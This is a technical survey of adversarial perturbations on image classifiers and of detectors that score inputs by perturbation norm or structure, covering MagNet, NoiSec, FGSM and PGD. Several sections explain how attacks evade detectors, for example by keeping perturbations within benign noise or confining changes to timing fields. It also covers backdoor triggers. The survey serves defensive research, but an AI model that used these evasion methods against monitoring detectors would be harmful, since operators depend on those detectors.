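# Norm or structure: what marks a perturbation as adversarial, and how detectors should score it

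## Adversarial perturbations and how detectors score them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The usual example is an image classifier that labels a photograph of a panda correctly, then names another animal after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such changes for every network and every image they tried, and named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) similarly defines an adversarial example as an input that looks natural but comes from a small, deliberate alteration of a real one.

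One defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector, a separate program that inspects each input and flags any that seem to contain an adversarial perturbation. A detector can measure how large the suspected change is, expressed as a norm, or how the change is arranged, which the literature loosely calls its structure.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a greyscale image by one number per pixel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a colour image by three. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. A final step, the softmax, turns the results into numbers between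 0 and 1 that sum to 1. Users read these as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest value.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes training as a search for the weights that minimise a loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

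Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss. Once the weights are fixed, the loss still depends on the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel's value increases. An attacker can use this gradient to change the pixels in ways that raise the loss.

### The size of a perturbation

If x is the original input and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. A norm is a single number for the size of δ, and three norms recur throughout the literature:

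- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary straight-line distance between x and x + δ.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

They can rank the same perturbations differently, as three changes to a 100-pixel image illustrate.

| Perturbation | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
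| Every pixel up by 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Half the pixels up by 0.1, half down by 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One pixel up by 1, the rest unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same value for every norm, although one perturbation brightens the whole image evenly and the other could be a checkerboard. None of the three norms depends on the signs or positions of the changes, so shuffling the values of δ among the pixels leaves all three unchanged.

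An attack usually works within a budget ε, the largest norm its perturbation may have. The budget is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. Carlini and Wagner point out that no distance metric matches human judgements of similarity exactly, and they leave the search for a better one to later work.

### How attacks compute a perturbation

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines the attacker's task as finding the perturbation δ, within the allowed budget, that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label.

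The simplest method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up where the gradient of the loss is positive and down where it is negative. For small changes, a linear approximation gives the rise in the loss as the sum, over all pixels, of the change to the pixel times its entry in the gradient. If no pixel may move by more than ε, these moves make that sum as large as possible.

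Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. Take a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the model's score by εmn, which grows with n while the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, with ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the score moves by 3.9. Random noise with zero mean moves it by zero on average, because the positive and negative changes tend to cancel. In their experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced a 99.9% error rate in a shallow classifier of handwritten digits and 89.4% in a deeper network. On a photograph, ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label GoogLeNet returned.

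Iterated attacks take repeated gradient steps. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues recomputes the gradient after each small step and clips the result so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value. Each of their steps changed a pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same scheme, projecting the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step goes outside the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within that range, up to 100,000 for a single image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

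Other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Szegedy and colleagues did so in the first experiments, and Carlini and Wagner built stronger versions for several norms. The difference matters for detecting attacks by size, because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, whereas a minimum-norm attack perturbs each image only as much as needed to change its label.

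All of these methods use the model's gradient, so they are white-box attacks, which require access to the target model's parameters. A black-box attack doesn't need that access. The attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model, and it often misleads the target as well. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of their examples also misled networks trained separately on different data.

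Attackers also use universal perturbations and backdoor triggers. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the predicted label of most images when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found ones with an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale that succeeded on 78% to 94% of unseen images, depending on the network. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that a model was secretly trained to respond to with a chosen output. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier to read stop signs as speed limits when the signs had a sticker on them.

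Papers differ on whether an attack must succeed to count as adversarial. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) requires that the classifier err and that the input be artificial, which excludes ordinary mistakes on natural photographs. Kurakin and colleagues apply the term to every image their methods generate, including those the model still classifies correctly. The looser usage suits research on detection, since a defender has reason to want an alarm for failed attempts too.

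### From anomaly score to alarm

Meng and Chen's detector follows the usual steps. They train an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and then rebuild its input, on normal images only. For a new input x, the autoencoder produces a cleaned reconstruction A(x). The residual x − A(x) serves as an estimate of the perturbation δ, which the defender cannot compute directly without the original image. The detector then reduces the residual to an anomaly score, in this case its ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

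Meng and Chen run the detector on normal images held out of training and choose a threshold that flags no more than a set share of them. This requires no examples of attacks, so they don't have to guess what an attacker will do.

The same defence includes a second detector, which runs the target model on both x and A(x) and scores how far the two sets of output probabilities diverge, rather than the size of the residual. Meng and Chen added it because some adversarial inputs leave only a small residual even though the model's outputs for x and A(x) are very different.

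Three quantities measure how well a score separates attacks from benign inputs. Suppose a detector gives four benign inputs scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and three attacks scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.55 it flags two of the three, a recall of 67%. With a threshold of 0.35 it flags all three.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. This is zero at a threshold of 0.55, and one in four, or 25%, at 0.35.
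- The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random attack scores above a random benign input. There are twelve such pairs here, and the attack has the higher score in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign inputs. AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a choice of threshold, but this also means it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 90 of them and also flags 4,995 benign inputs. Recall at a low false positive rate is therefore often more useful than AUROC, and two detectors with equal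 AUROC can differ widely on it.

### The claim that structure makes a perturbation malicious

*Let the Noise Speak* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents NoiSec, a detector that passes the residual through the target model and scores the resulting internal features. The June 2024 preprint states that "the mere norm of the noises is not what makes it malicious" and attributes the malice to structure. According to the preprint, malicious noise may look random to a person, but it has a systematic pattern that draws a distinctive response from the target model. An adversarial perturbation lines up with the gradient of that model's loss, and a backdoored model has memorised its trigger. Benign noise, meaning a change that nobody computed to mislead the model, has neither property even when it is just as large.

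The statement supports two claims, and they call for different evidence.

The causal claim is that a perturbation changes the model's output because of how its values are arranged, and that its norm alone does not explain the effect. An experimenter can test this by rearranging the values while holding the norm fixed and observing the target model's output. Size still matters once the arrangement is right. When Shahriar and colleagues ran BIM on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, fewer than 20% of attacks succeeded at budgets below 0.002, and all of them succeeded at 0.02. The defensible causal claim is therefore that a given norm is not sufficient for harm, which is weaker than saying that the norm is irrelevant.

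The other claim is that an anomaly score used for detection should measure structure rather than norm. To test it, one would collect the benign inputs and attacks that a detector is likely to receive, compute both kinds of score, and compare their recall at a false positive rate the operator can accept. This comparison does not depend on what caused the model's error.

The second claim does not follow from the first without further premises, because a property can be an excellent sign of an attack without causing the damage. If a camera's sensor noise never exceeded an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, and attacks on its classifier always needed a norm of at least 2, a threshold of 1 on the true norm would catch every attack with no false alarms, even though the norm explains little about why the labels changed. Conversely, structure might cause all the damage and still make a poor score, because the detector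 can score only the residual. An autoencoder may leave part of the perturbation in its reconstruction, or it may fail to rebuild the edges of real objects, which then appear in the residual as harmless structure.

To get from cause to detection, one has to assume at least that benign and adversarial changes overlap in norm, that the harmful structure survives in the residual, and that benign changes seldom share it. Shahriar and colleagues offer some evidence for the last two. In their examples, the target model's features for the reconstructed noise resemble those for the noise actually added, and benign noise produces weak, scattered features. They assume the overlap in norm, because they generate benign noise by randomising the adversarial perturbations, which gives each attack a benign counterpart of the same magnitude. This is a demanding test of a structure-based score, but it also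 makes the comparison with norms uninformative, since a score equal to the perturbation's true norm would have an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. Whether norms overlap outside the laboratory depends on the sensor and the setting, and could easily differ between a roadside camera at night and a scanner in a well-controlled hospital room.

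## The norm of a perturbation as an anomaly score

Research on adversarial examples first used norms to limit how much an attacker could change an input. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a dog, and a classifier would be right to change its answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a meaningful defence has to assume reasonable constraints on the attacker, who could otherwise alter an image's meaning or flip bits in the model's weights.

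A norm bound became the usual constraint on perturbations because, as *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously. The bound is also easy to compute and gives robustness an exact meaning. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defines a classifier F as locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. According to *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), researchers mostly use the ℓp family of norms to measure how much an attack changes an input, a practice that began with image attacks whose changes had to be invisible to people.

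A detector that flags large perturbations works only if attacks are larger than the changes that benign inputs already contain. A perturbation budget does not by itself justify scoring inputs by norm, because it limits only the maximum size of an attack.

### MagNet's two scores

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) is based on the idea that natural images occupy only a small region, called a manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. Random pixel values, for example, almost never form a handwritten digit. Meng and Chen expected adversarial examples to lie off the manifold. They trained an autoencoder A only on clean images, so its reconstructions should stay close to the manifold, and the norm of the residual x − A(x) then estimates how far an input x lies from it.

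A detector that scores perturbations by their ℓp norm responds more to the largest change in any pixel when p is higher, and weighs all the changes more evenly when p is lower. Meng and Chen found that two detectors were sufficient, one using the ℓ1 norm and the other the ℓ2 norm.

Their other score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the target model's output probabilities for x, written P, and those for A(x), written Q:

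JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log(Q(i)/M(i)),

where the sums run over the classes and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed 0.69. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before reconstruction, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the score is about 0.28.

This score was at first useless for very confident models, because their top softmax probability was almost 1 both before and after reconstruction. Meng and Chen solved this by dividing the softmax inputs by a constant T, the temperature. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class's input exceeds the other's by 20 before reconstruction and by 10 afterwards. With T = 1, both top probabilities round to 1.000, but with T = 10 they are 0.88 and 0.73.

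Because a model's outputs depend on how a perturbation is arranged, MagNet combined the residual norm with a structure-based divergence score. Only the divergence score requires access to the target model, since it uses the model's probabilities.

MagNet also tries to repair the inputs it does not flag, by giving the classifier A(x) in place of x. Meng and Chen call the autoencoder in this role a reformer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they detected with residual norms alone and let each detector flag at most 0.1% of clean validation images. On CIFAR-10, they needed an ℓ1 detector and two divergence detectors, with limits of 0.5% and 1%. The full defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST, and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

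The table shows how perturbation size affected MagNet's performance against iterated gradient attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. In the last column, an attack counts as stopped if MagNet flagged it or the classifier labelled it correctly.

| Norm the attack limits | Budget | Accuracy without MagNet | Attacks stopped with MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.010 | 28.6% | 96.0% |
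| ℓ∞ | 0.025 | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| ℓ2 | 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |

Under both norms, the larger budget did more damage to the undefended classifier but less to the defended one. This would be expected if larger perturbations are easier to detect, although the figures combine the effects of both scores and the reformer. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), concludes that reconstruction error alone works only against large perturbations.

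The residual norm remains in use. *SAGEGAN* (2026), a malware detector that reconstructs its inputs as images, adds the ℓ1 norm of the residual to a term, computed with a second network, that measures how unrealistic the input is.

### Large benign residuals and small attacks

A norm-based score works only if benign residuals are smaller than malicious ones. In the *NoiSec* (2024) preprint, Shahriar and colleagues describe two ways this condition fails. A broken sensor, missing data or a natural change in the scene can produce a large benign residual and a false alarm. An attacker can also choose an ε small enough to keep the perturbation within the range of benign noise.

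Engineers rely on the first effect to find faults. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) scores windows of engine sensor readings by their mean squared reconstruction error. It flags a window whose error exceeds the training average by a set number of standard deviations, for example 2.5. *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) uses the mean absolute error, which is the ℓ1 norm divided by the number of readings. In both cases a high score points to failing equipment, with no attacker involved. An operator may well want to know about a fault, but can't tell from the norm alone whether a high score comes from a fault or an attack, which need different responses.

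Small attacks are hard to detect from the norm of the reconstruction residual. An autoencoder never reconstructs a clean image perfectly, so some residual r remains even without an attack. If the autoencoder removes the whole perturbation δ, and δ is unrelated to r, the squared ℓ2 norms add and the new residual has a norm of about √(‖r‖² + ‖δ‖²), which is close to ‖r‖ when ‖δ‖ is much smaller than ‖r‖.

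Shahriar and colleagues lowered their classifier's accuracy from 83.3% to about 40% using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 0.28. If the clean residual has a norm of 2, such a perturbation raises that norm to only 2.02. Ordinary differences between images could easily hide this 1% increase. A perturbation with a norm of 1.74 would raise the residual's norm to 2.65, an increase of about a third.

The location of the error can help detect an attack when its total size does not. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies an attack on a system that flags network traffic with a high reconstruction error. The system represents 235 packets as an image with one row per packet and 235 columns, 32 of which encode the time since the previous packet. The attack changes only those timing columns, lowering the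 total error until the malicious traffic passes as benign.

Bunzel and Siwakoti therefore scored the share of the absolute residual that falls in the timing columns. These are 32 of the 235 columns, so an evenly spread error would put about 14% of the residual there, and they set the threshold at 16%. If the autoencoder reconstructs other fields badly on benign traffic, the total error rises but the timing share does not. The detector raised 2 false alarms on 39,058 unaltered traffic windows and missed 111 of 39,058 adversarial ones.

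The detector did worse in some cases than the aggregate result suggests. For one smart bulb, it caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service-detection probes. Bunzel and Siwakoti also built the score around the columns they knew the attack would change, so an attack on other fields could evade it. They assumed that the attacker was unaware of the score.

### Disagreement between norms

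The same perturbations can also rank differently under different norms, and the gap widens as images grow. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255, a common budget in robustness research, gives an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L∞ norm of about 0.03. Changing a single value by its full range gives 1 under both norms, so the first perturbation is larger under L2 but smaller under L∞.

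| Perturbation of 3,072 values | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 |
| One value changed by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change to one value is 32 times as large as the even change to all values under the ℓ∞ norm, but only 1/96 as large under the ℓ1 norm. If a dead camera pixel causes the single change and an attack causes the even one, an ℓ∞ score ranks the harmless fault above the attack, while an ℓ1 score ranks them correctly. If the attack causes the single change and a harmless fault causes the even one, the ℓ∞ score ranks them correctly and the ℓ1 score does not.

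For a perturbation δ of an image with n values, the norms obey ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂. With 3,072 values, √n is about 55, so two perturbations with the same ℓ2 norm can differ in ℓ1 norm by a factor of up to about 55. The effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², measures how widely a perturbation spreads. It is 1 when only one value changes and 3,072 when all the values change by amounts equal in size.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used this quantity to study how much freedom an ℓ1 budget leaves the attacker. ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget but also capped the change to any one value, enforcing both limits at every step of the attack. They tested three attacks on six standard classifiers. In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the original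 attack's success. At the caps they selected, the median peak fell by 80% and the median effective support nearly tripled.

A capped attack might look more spread out merely because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image, with the capped perturbation's actual ℓ1 norm as the new budget. The medians for one of the attacks, APGD-ℓ1, still differed greatly:

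| Images | Version | Largest single change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Capped | 0.0627 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uncapped | 0.3060 | 37.2 |
| ImageNet | Capped | 0.0157 | 1,769.5 |
| ImageNet | Uncapped | 0.4569 | 215.2 |

The uncapped reruns succeeded on 99.3% of these CIFAR-10 images and 97.0% of these ImageNet images, so both versions were effective at the same ℓ1 norm. A detector that scored perturbations by their true ℓ1 norm could not tell the two apart. An ℓ∞ threshold of 0.1 would separate the typical capped perturbation from the typical uncapped one, but it would miss the capped attack. The effective supports also imply that the ℓ2 norm of the capped ImageNet perturbations was about 35% of that of the uncapped ones. An attacker can therefore reduce one norm substantially without reducing another.

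This flexibility has limits. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished perturbations to the same cap, without letting the attack compensate elsewhere, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 92% to 47% for APGD-ℓ1 and from 92% to 4% for another attack. Some robustly trained classifiers were also more sensitive to the cap. Against two of them, APGD-ℓ1 met the 95% criterion only without a cap.

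Shirian and colleagues did not test any detectors, but earlier results on MagNet are consistent with their findings. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet did well against ℓ2-based attacks but less well against ℓ1-based ones, even when the attacker did not know about the defence. Using several norms at once closes some of these gaps, but each added threshold produces additional false alarms. Adding effective support would still leave out the signs and positions of the changes, which the norms also ignore.

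### Leaving small perturbations to the classifier

The advantages of a norm-based score are mostly practical. It takes one pass through an autoencoder and a sum to compute, requires no access to the target model, and responds to any change that leaves a large residual. Its weakness against small perturbations would matter less if the classifier were robust to them.

Rojas (2025), in the Leiden University master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, argues for combining robust training and verification with a detector. Robust training exposes a classifier to adversarial examples while it learns, and verification tries to prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes the label. Both work best for small budgets. Rojas argues that detectors are usually more effective against larger attacks and in many cases are the only defence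 that can deal with them. For the combination to work, the ranges of perturbation sizes that the classifier and the detector can handle must overlap, so that no perturbation can both mislead the classifier and escape the detector.

MagNet already divided the work in a similar way. Its detector filters out large perturbations and its reformer corrects the small ones that remain, as described in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018). On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen found that as they strengthened Carlini and Wagner's attack, the reformer began to fail before the detector became reliable. Overall performance therefore dipped at intermediate attack strengths, though it stayed above 80%.

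Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, formalised the idea by assigning a penalty to each rejected input. The penalty is highest for a clean input and never rises as the perturbation grows. In one version it is 1 − r/ε for a perturbation of norm r and a budget of ε, so rejecting an input perturbed by half the budget incurs a penalty of 0.5. They introduced the penalty because earlier measures let a defence reject slightly perturbed inputs without one. One defence rejected under 2% of clean MNIST digits, but for 99.3% of the digits it rejected at least one version with a perturbation of ℓ∞ norm 0.02 or less, a twentieth of the budget.

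Chen and colleagues also proved that rejection can help. They take any two-class classifier and reject every input within 0.4ε of its decision boundary, where the label changes. A rejection counts as an error only if the perturbation is no larger than 0.2ε, so an attacker can cause such an error only if the original input lies within 0.6ε of the boundary. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker must push the input at least 0.4ε past the boundary. If perturbations are limited to ε, this also requires an original input within 0.6ε. The classifier with rejection therefore does at least as well against perturbations of up to ε as the original does against perturbations of up to 0.6ε.

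In this proof, the norm determines the penalty for a rejection, but the decision to reject depends on the distance to the boundary. Rojas's detector uses ten small networks trained on clean images to imitate the target model's internal features. It scores an input by how badly the networks imitate those features and how much they disagree with each other, so it doesn't measure the norm of the input perturbation either. Both works support using a detector for large perturbations, but neither shows that the detector should use the norm as its score.

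Current classifiers also need a detector that catches small perturbations. With FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Rojas's average score crossed the alarm thresholds only at budgets between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier had already lost accuracy. Robust training would reduce the need for a detector but not remove it. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of clean images correctly, but only 27% to 64% under attack at 8/255. The best of ten models in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, reaches 70.69% under attack.

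Even perfect robustness at 8/255 would not remove the problem if the classifier and the detector used different norms. Suppose that verification covers every perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm up to 8/255, and that the detector flags those with an ℓ1 norm of at least 96, which is about the norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. An attacker who changes a single value by 1 is far outside the verified range, but the detector would miss the change because its ℓ1 norm is only 1.

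## Perturbations of equal norm with different effects

Perturbations of equal norm can affect a classifier very differently, as the causal half of the NoiSec claim predicts. Most of the evidence comes from matched-norm controls, which compare perturbations with the same norm but different arrangements.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier labels 32 × 32 colour images, so it has d = 3,072 inputs. Half of its weights are +1 and half are −1, scattered over the image. Its score is the weighted sum of its inputs, and it returns one label if the score is above zero and another if it is below.

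Suppose an attacker changes every value by ε = 8/255, up where the weight is +1 and down where it is −1. Each change adds ε to the score, so the total shift is εd, or about 96. Shuffling the values of this perturbation at random preserves every ℓp norm, but about half of the changes now raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The shift averages zero over all shuffles, with a typical size of about ε√d, or 1.7. The aligned perturbation therefore has √d, or about 55, times the effect of a typical shuffled one.

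The four perturbations below have the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

| Perturbation | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Up where the weight is +1, down where it is −1 | +96.4 |
| The same values in random order | Within ±3.4 for 95% of orders |
| Every value up | 0 |
| Down where the weight is +1, up where it is −1 | −96.4 |

If an image has a score of 10, the last perturbation easily changes its label. An attacker could reduce ε to 0.0033, less than one step in an 8-bit image, and still change the label. A random order at 8/255 would change the label less than once in a hundred million tries. Its typical shift would reach 10 only at an ε of about 46/255.

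The third row, an even brightening of the whole image, is the most orderly of the four to a human eye and has no effect at all. The harmful pattern looks like static, because the weights are scattered. What matters in this example is how the perturbation is arranged relative to the model's weights. In symbols, the shift is

w · δ = ‖w‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ,

where w is the list of weights and θ is the angle between w and δ. The cosine is 1 for the aligned perturbation, about 0.018 in size for a typical shuffled one, and 0 for the brightening. In a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of w for small changes, and the cosine measures the perturbation's gradient alignment.

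Equal weights give the largest possible ratio between the effect of the aligned pattern and that of its shuffled copies. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio would be about 44 instead of 55.

### The distance to an error in a random direction

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of the √d result in *Robustness of classifiers*. They compared the norms needed to change a label, rather than the effects of perturbations of equal norm. In their comparison, r* is the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, and r_S is the smallest that does so by combining only m randomly chosen directions. With m = 1, a single random direction is scaled until the label changes. With m = d, the attacker can use every direction, so r_S equals r*.

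For a linear classifier, the result is

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂ ≤ ‖r_S‖₂ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂

with high probability. The constants ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the probability chosen, but not on d. The reason is geometric. The shortest route to the decision boundary runs at right angles to it, and a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/√d with that route, so reaching the boundary takes roughly √d times as far.

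In the example that Fawzi and colleagues plot, both constants lie between 0.8 and 1.3 when m is at least 250. For a single direction, the same settings give a range of about 0.3√d to 33√d. The upper end is high because some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the proof for them needs a further condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary without crossing it, at whichever point and side makes that ball smallest. For each class near the image, this radius must be at least 5ζ₂ · d/m times the distance from the image to that class's boundary. The bounds then hold with slightly looser constants. The requirement is strict for a single random direction, where the radius has to exceed 15,000 times the distance when d = 3,072.

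This curvature is hard to measure in thousands of dimensions, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries were nearly flat except where the regions of three classes met. They also tested the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and values of m from d down to d/100. The measured ratio of ‖r_S‖₂ to ‖r*‖₂ averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m). Because the tests stopped at d/100, they support the formula more directly for partly random perturbations than for a single random direction.

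Even limited control helps an attacker a great deal. If m is 1% of d, the required norm is only about ten times the minimum. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. The best combination changed the label and was too faint to see.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) established a relation between robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case perturbations for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to sparse noise, rounding errors and correlated Gaussian noise.

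When a perturbation's norm is well above ‖r*‖₂ and well below √d · ‖r*‖₂, it changes the label if it points in the most effective direction but not if it points in a typical random one. This range is wide for the ImageNet classifiers in these tests, where √d is about 400.

### Matched norms in image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues made the first matched-norm comparison in the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They trained three small networks on halves of MNIST and computed minimum-norm attacks on each. The attacks changed pixels by a root-mean-square average of about 0.06. Every attack misled the network it targeted, because the method enlarges a perturbation until it succeeds. The error rates on the other two networks are more informative, because the attacks were not computed for them. Those rates were between 5.1% and 26.2%, while Gaussian noise with a standard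 deviation of 0.06 produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above the 2.0% to 2.1% on clean images.

Szegedy and colleagues then scaled the perturbations up to 0.1. The error rates on the other networks rose to between 22% and 98%, while Gaussian noise of that size still caused less than 3% error. Even with noise of standard deviation 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%. These are old figures for tiny networks, but the comparison is still made the same way.

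Goodfellow and colleagues compared training on FGSM perturbations with training on random perturbations of equal norm. A network trained on FGSM perturbations of ε = 0.25 had an error rate of 17.9% under FGSM attack, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. They trained another network with every pixel randomly moved up or down by ε, which gives the same norms as FGSM before any clipping. Its error rate under attack was 86.2%. The random changes mostly cancelled out, so they rarely produced a hard example for the network to learn from.

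Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled several perturbations to the same ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image, and added each to unseen ImageNet photographs. A random vector changed CaffeNet's label for 10% of the images, while their universal perturbation changed it for 85%.

For the intermediate case, they collected the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and scaled them all to the same length. Each of these vectors points straight at the decision boundary near its image. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a set of vectors has most in common, showed that the vectors were mostly combinations of a small number of directions. A random combination of the top 100 directions, out of more than 100,000, changed the label of 38% of new images. A later section discusses why classifiers have such shared directions.

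*Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) repeats the experiment on a smaller set of photographs. The universal perturbation changed 40% of labels at a norm of 2,000, whereas a random vector needed a norm of 10,000 to change as many.

The pattern also appears in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports an average failure rate of 24.25% under random noise with a budget of 4/255, and a rate that approached 100% under its computed perturbations.

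Two results from late 2026 complicate these comparisons. In the first, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026), an attack keeps the mean ℓ1 norm of its perturbation fixed but concentrates more of the perturbation in regions that matter to the model. On ImageNet, its success rate rose from 24.0% to 40.8% as the share of the perturbation in the most important tenth of the image grew from 10% to 21%. Matching one norm does not fix the others, however, and the ℓ∞ norm also rose, so part of the gain may come from larger local changes. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6%, then fell to 14.7% when the attack concentrated the perturbation further.

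The second, *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026), compares four kinds of noise, none of them computed to mislead a model. A singular value decomposition splits an image, treated as a table of numbers, into a sum of simple row-and-column patterns. One kind of noise changes only the strengths of the patterns already in the image. Another changes each pixel independently, a third shifts whole rows, and a fourth shifts whole columns. Soleymani and colleagues scaled all four to the same ℓ2 norm before clipping pixel values to the valid range.

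On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise confined to the image's own patterns did the least harm to accuracy, confidence and margins. Independent pixel noise, the least structured of the four types, was among the more harmful. These results contradict the simple rule that structured changes are dangerous and unstructured ones are safe.

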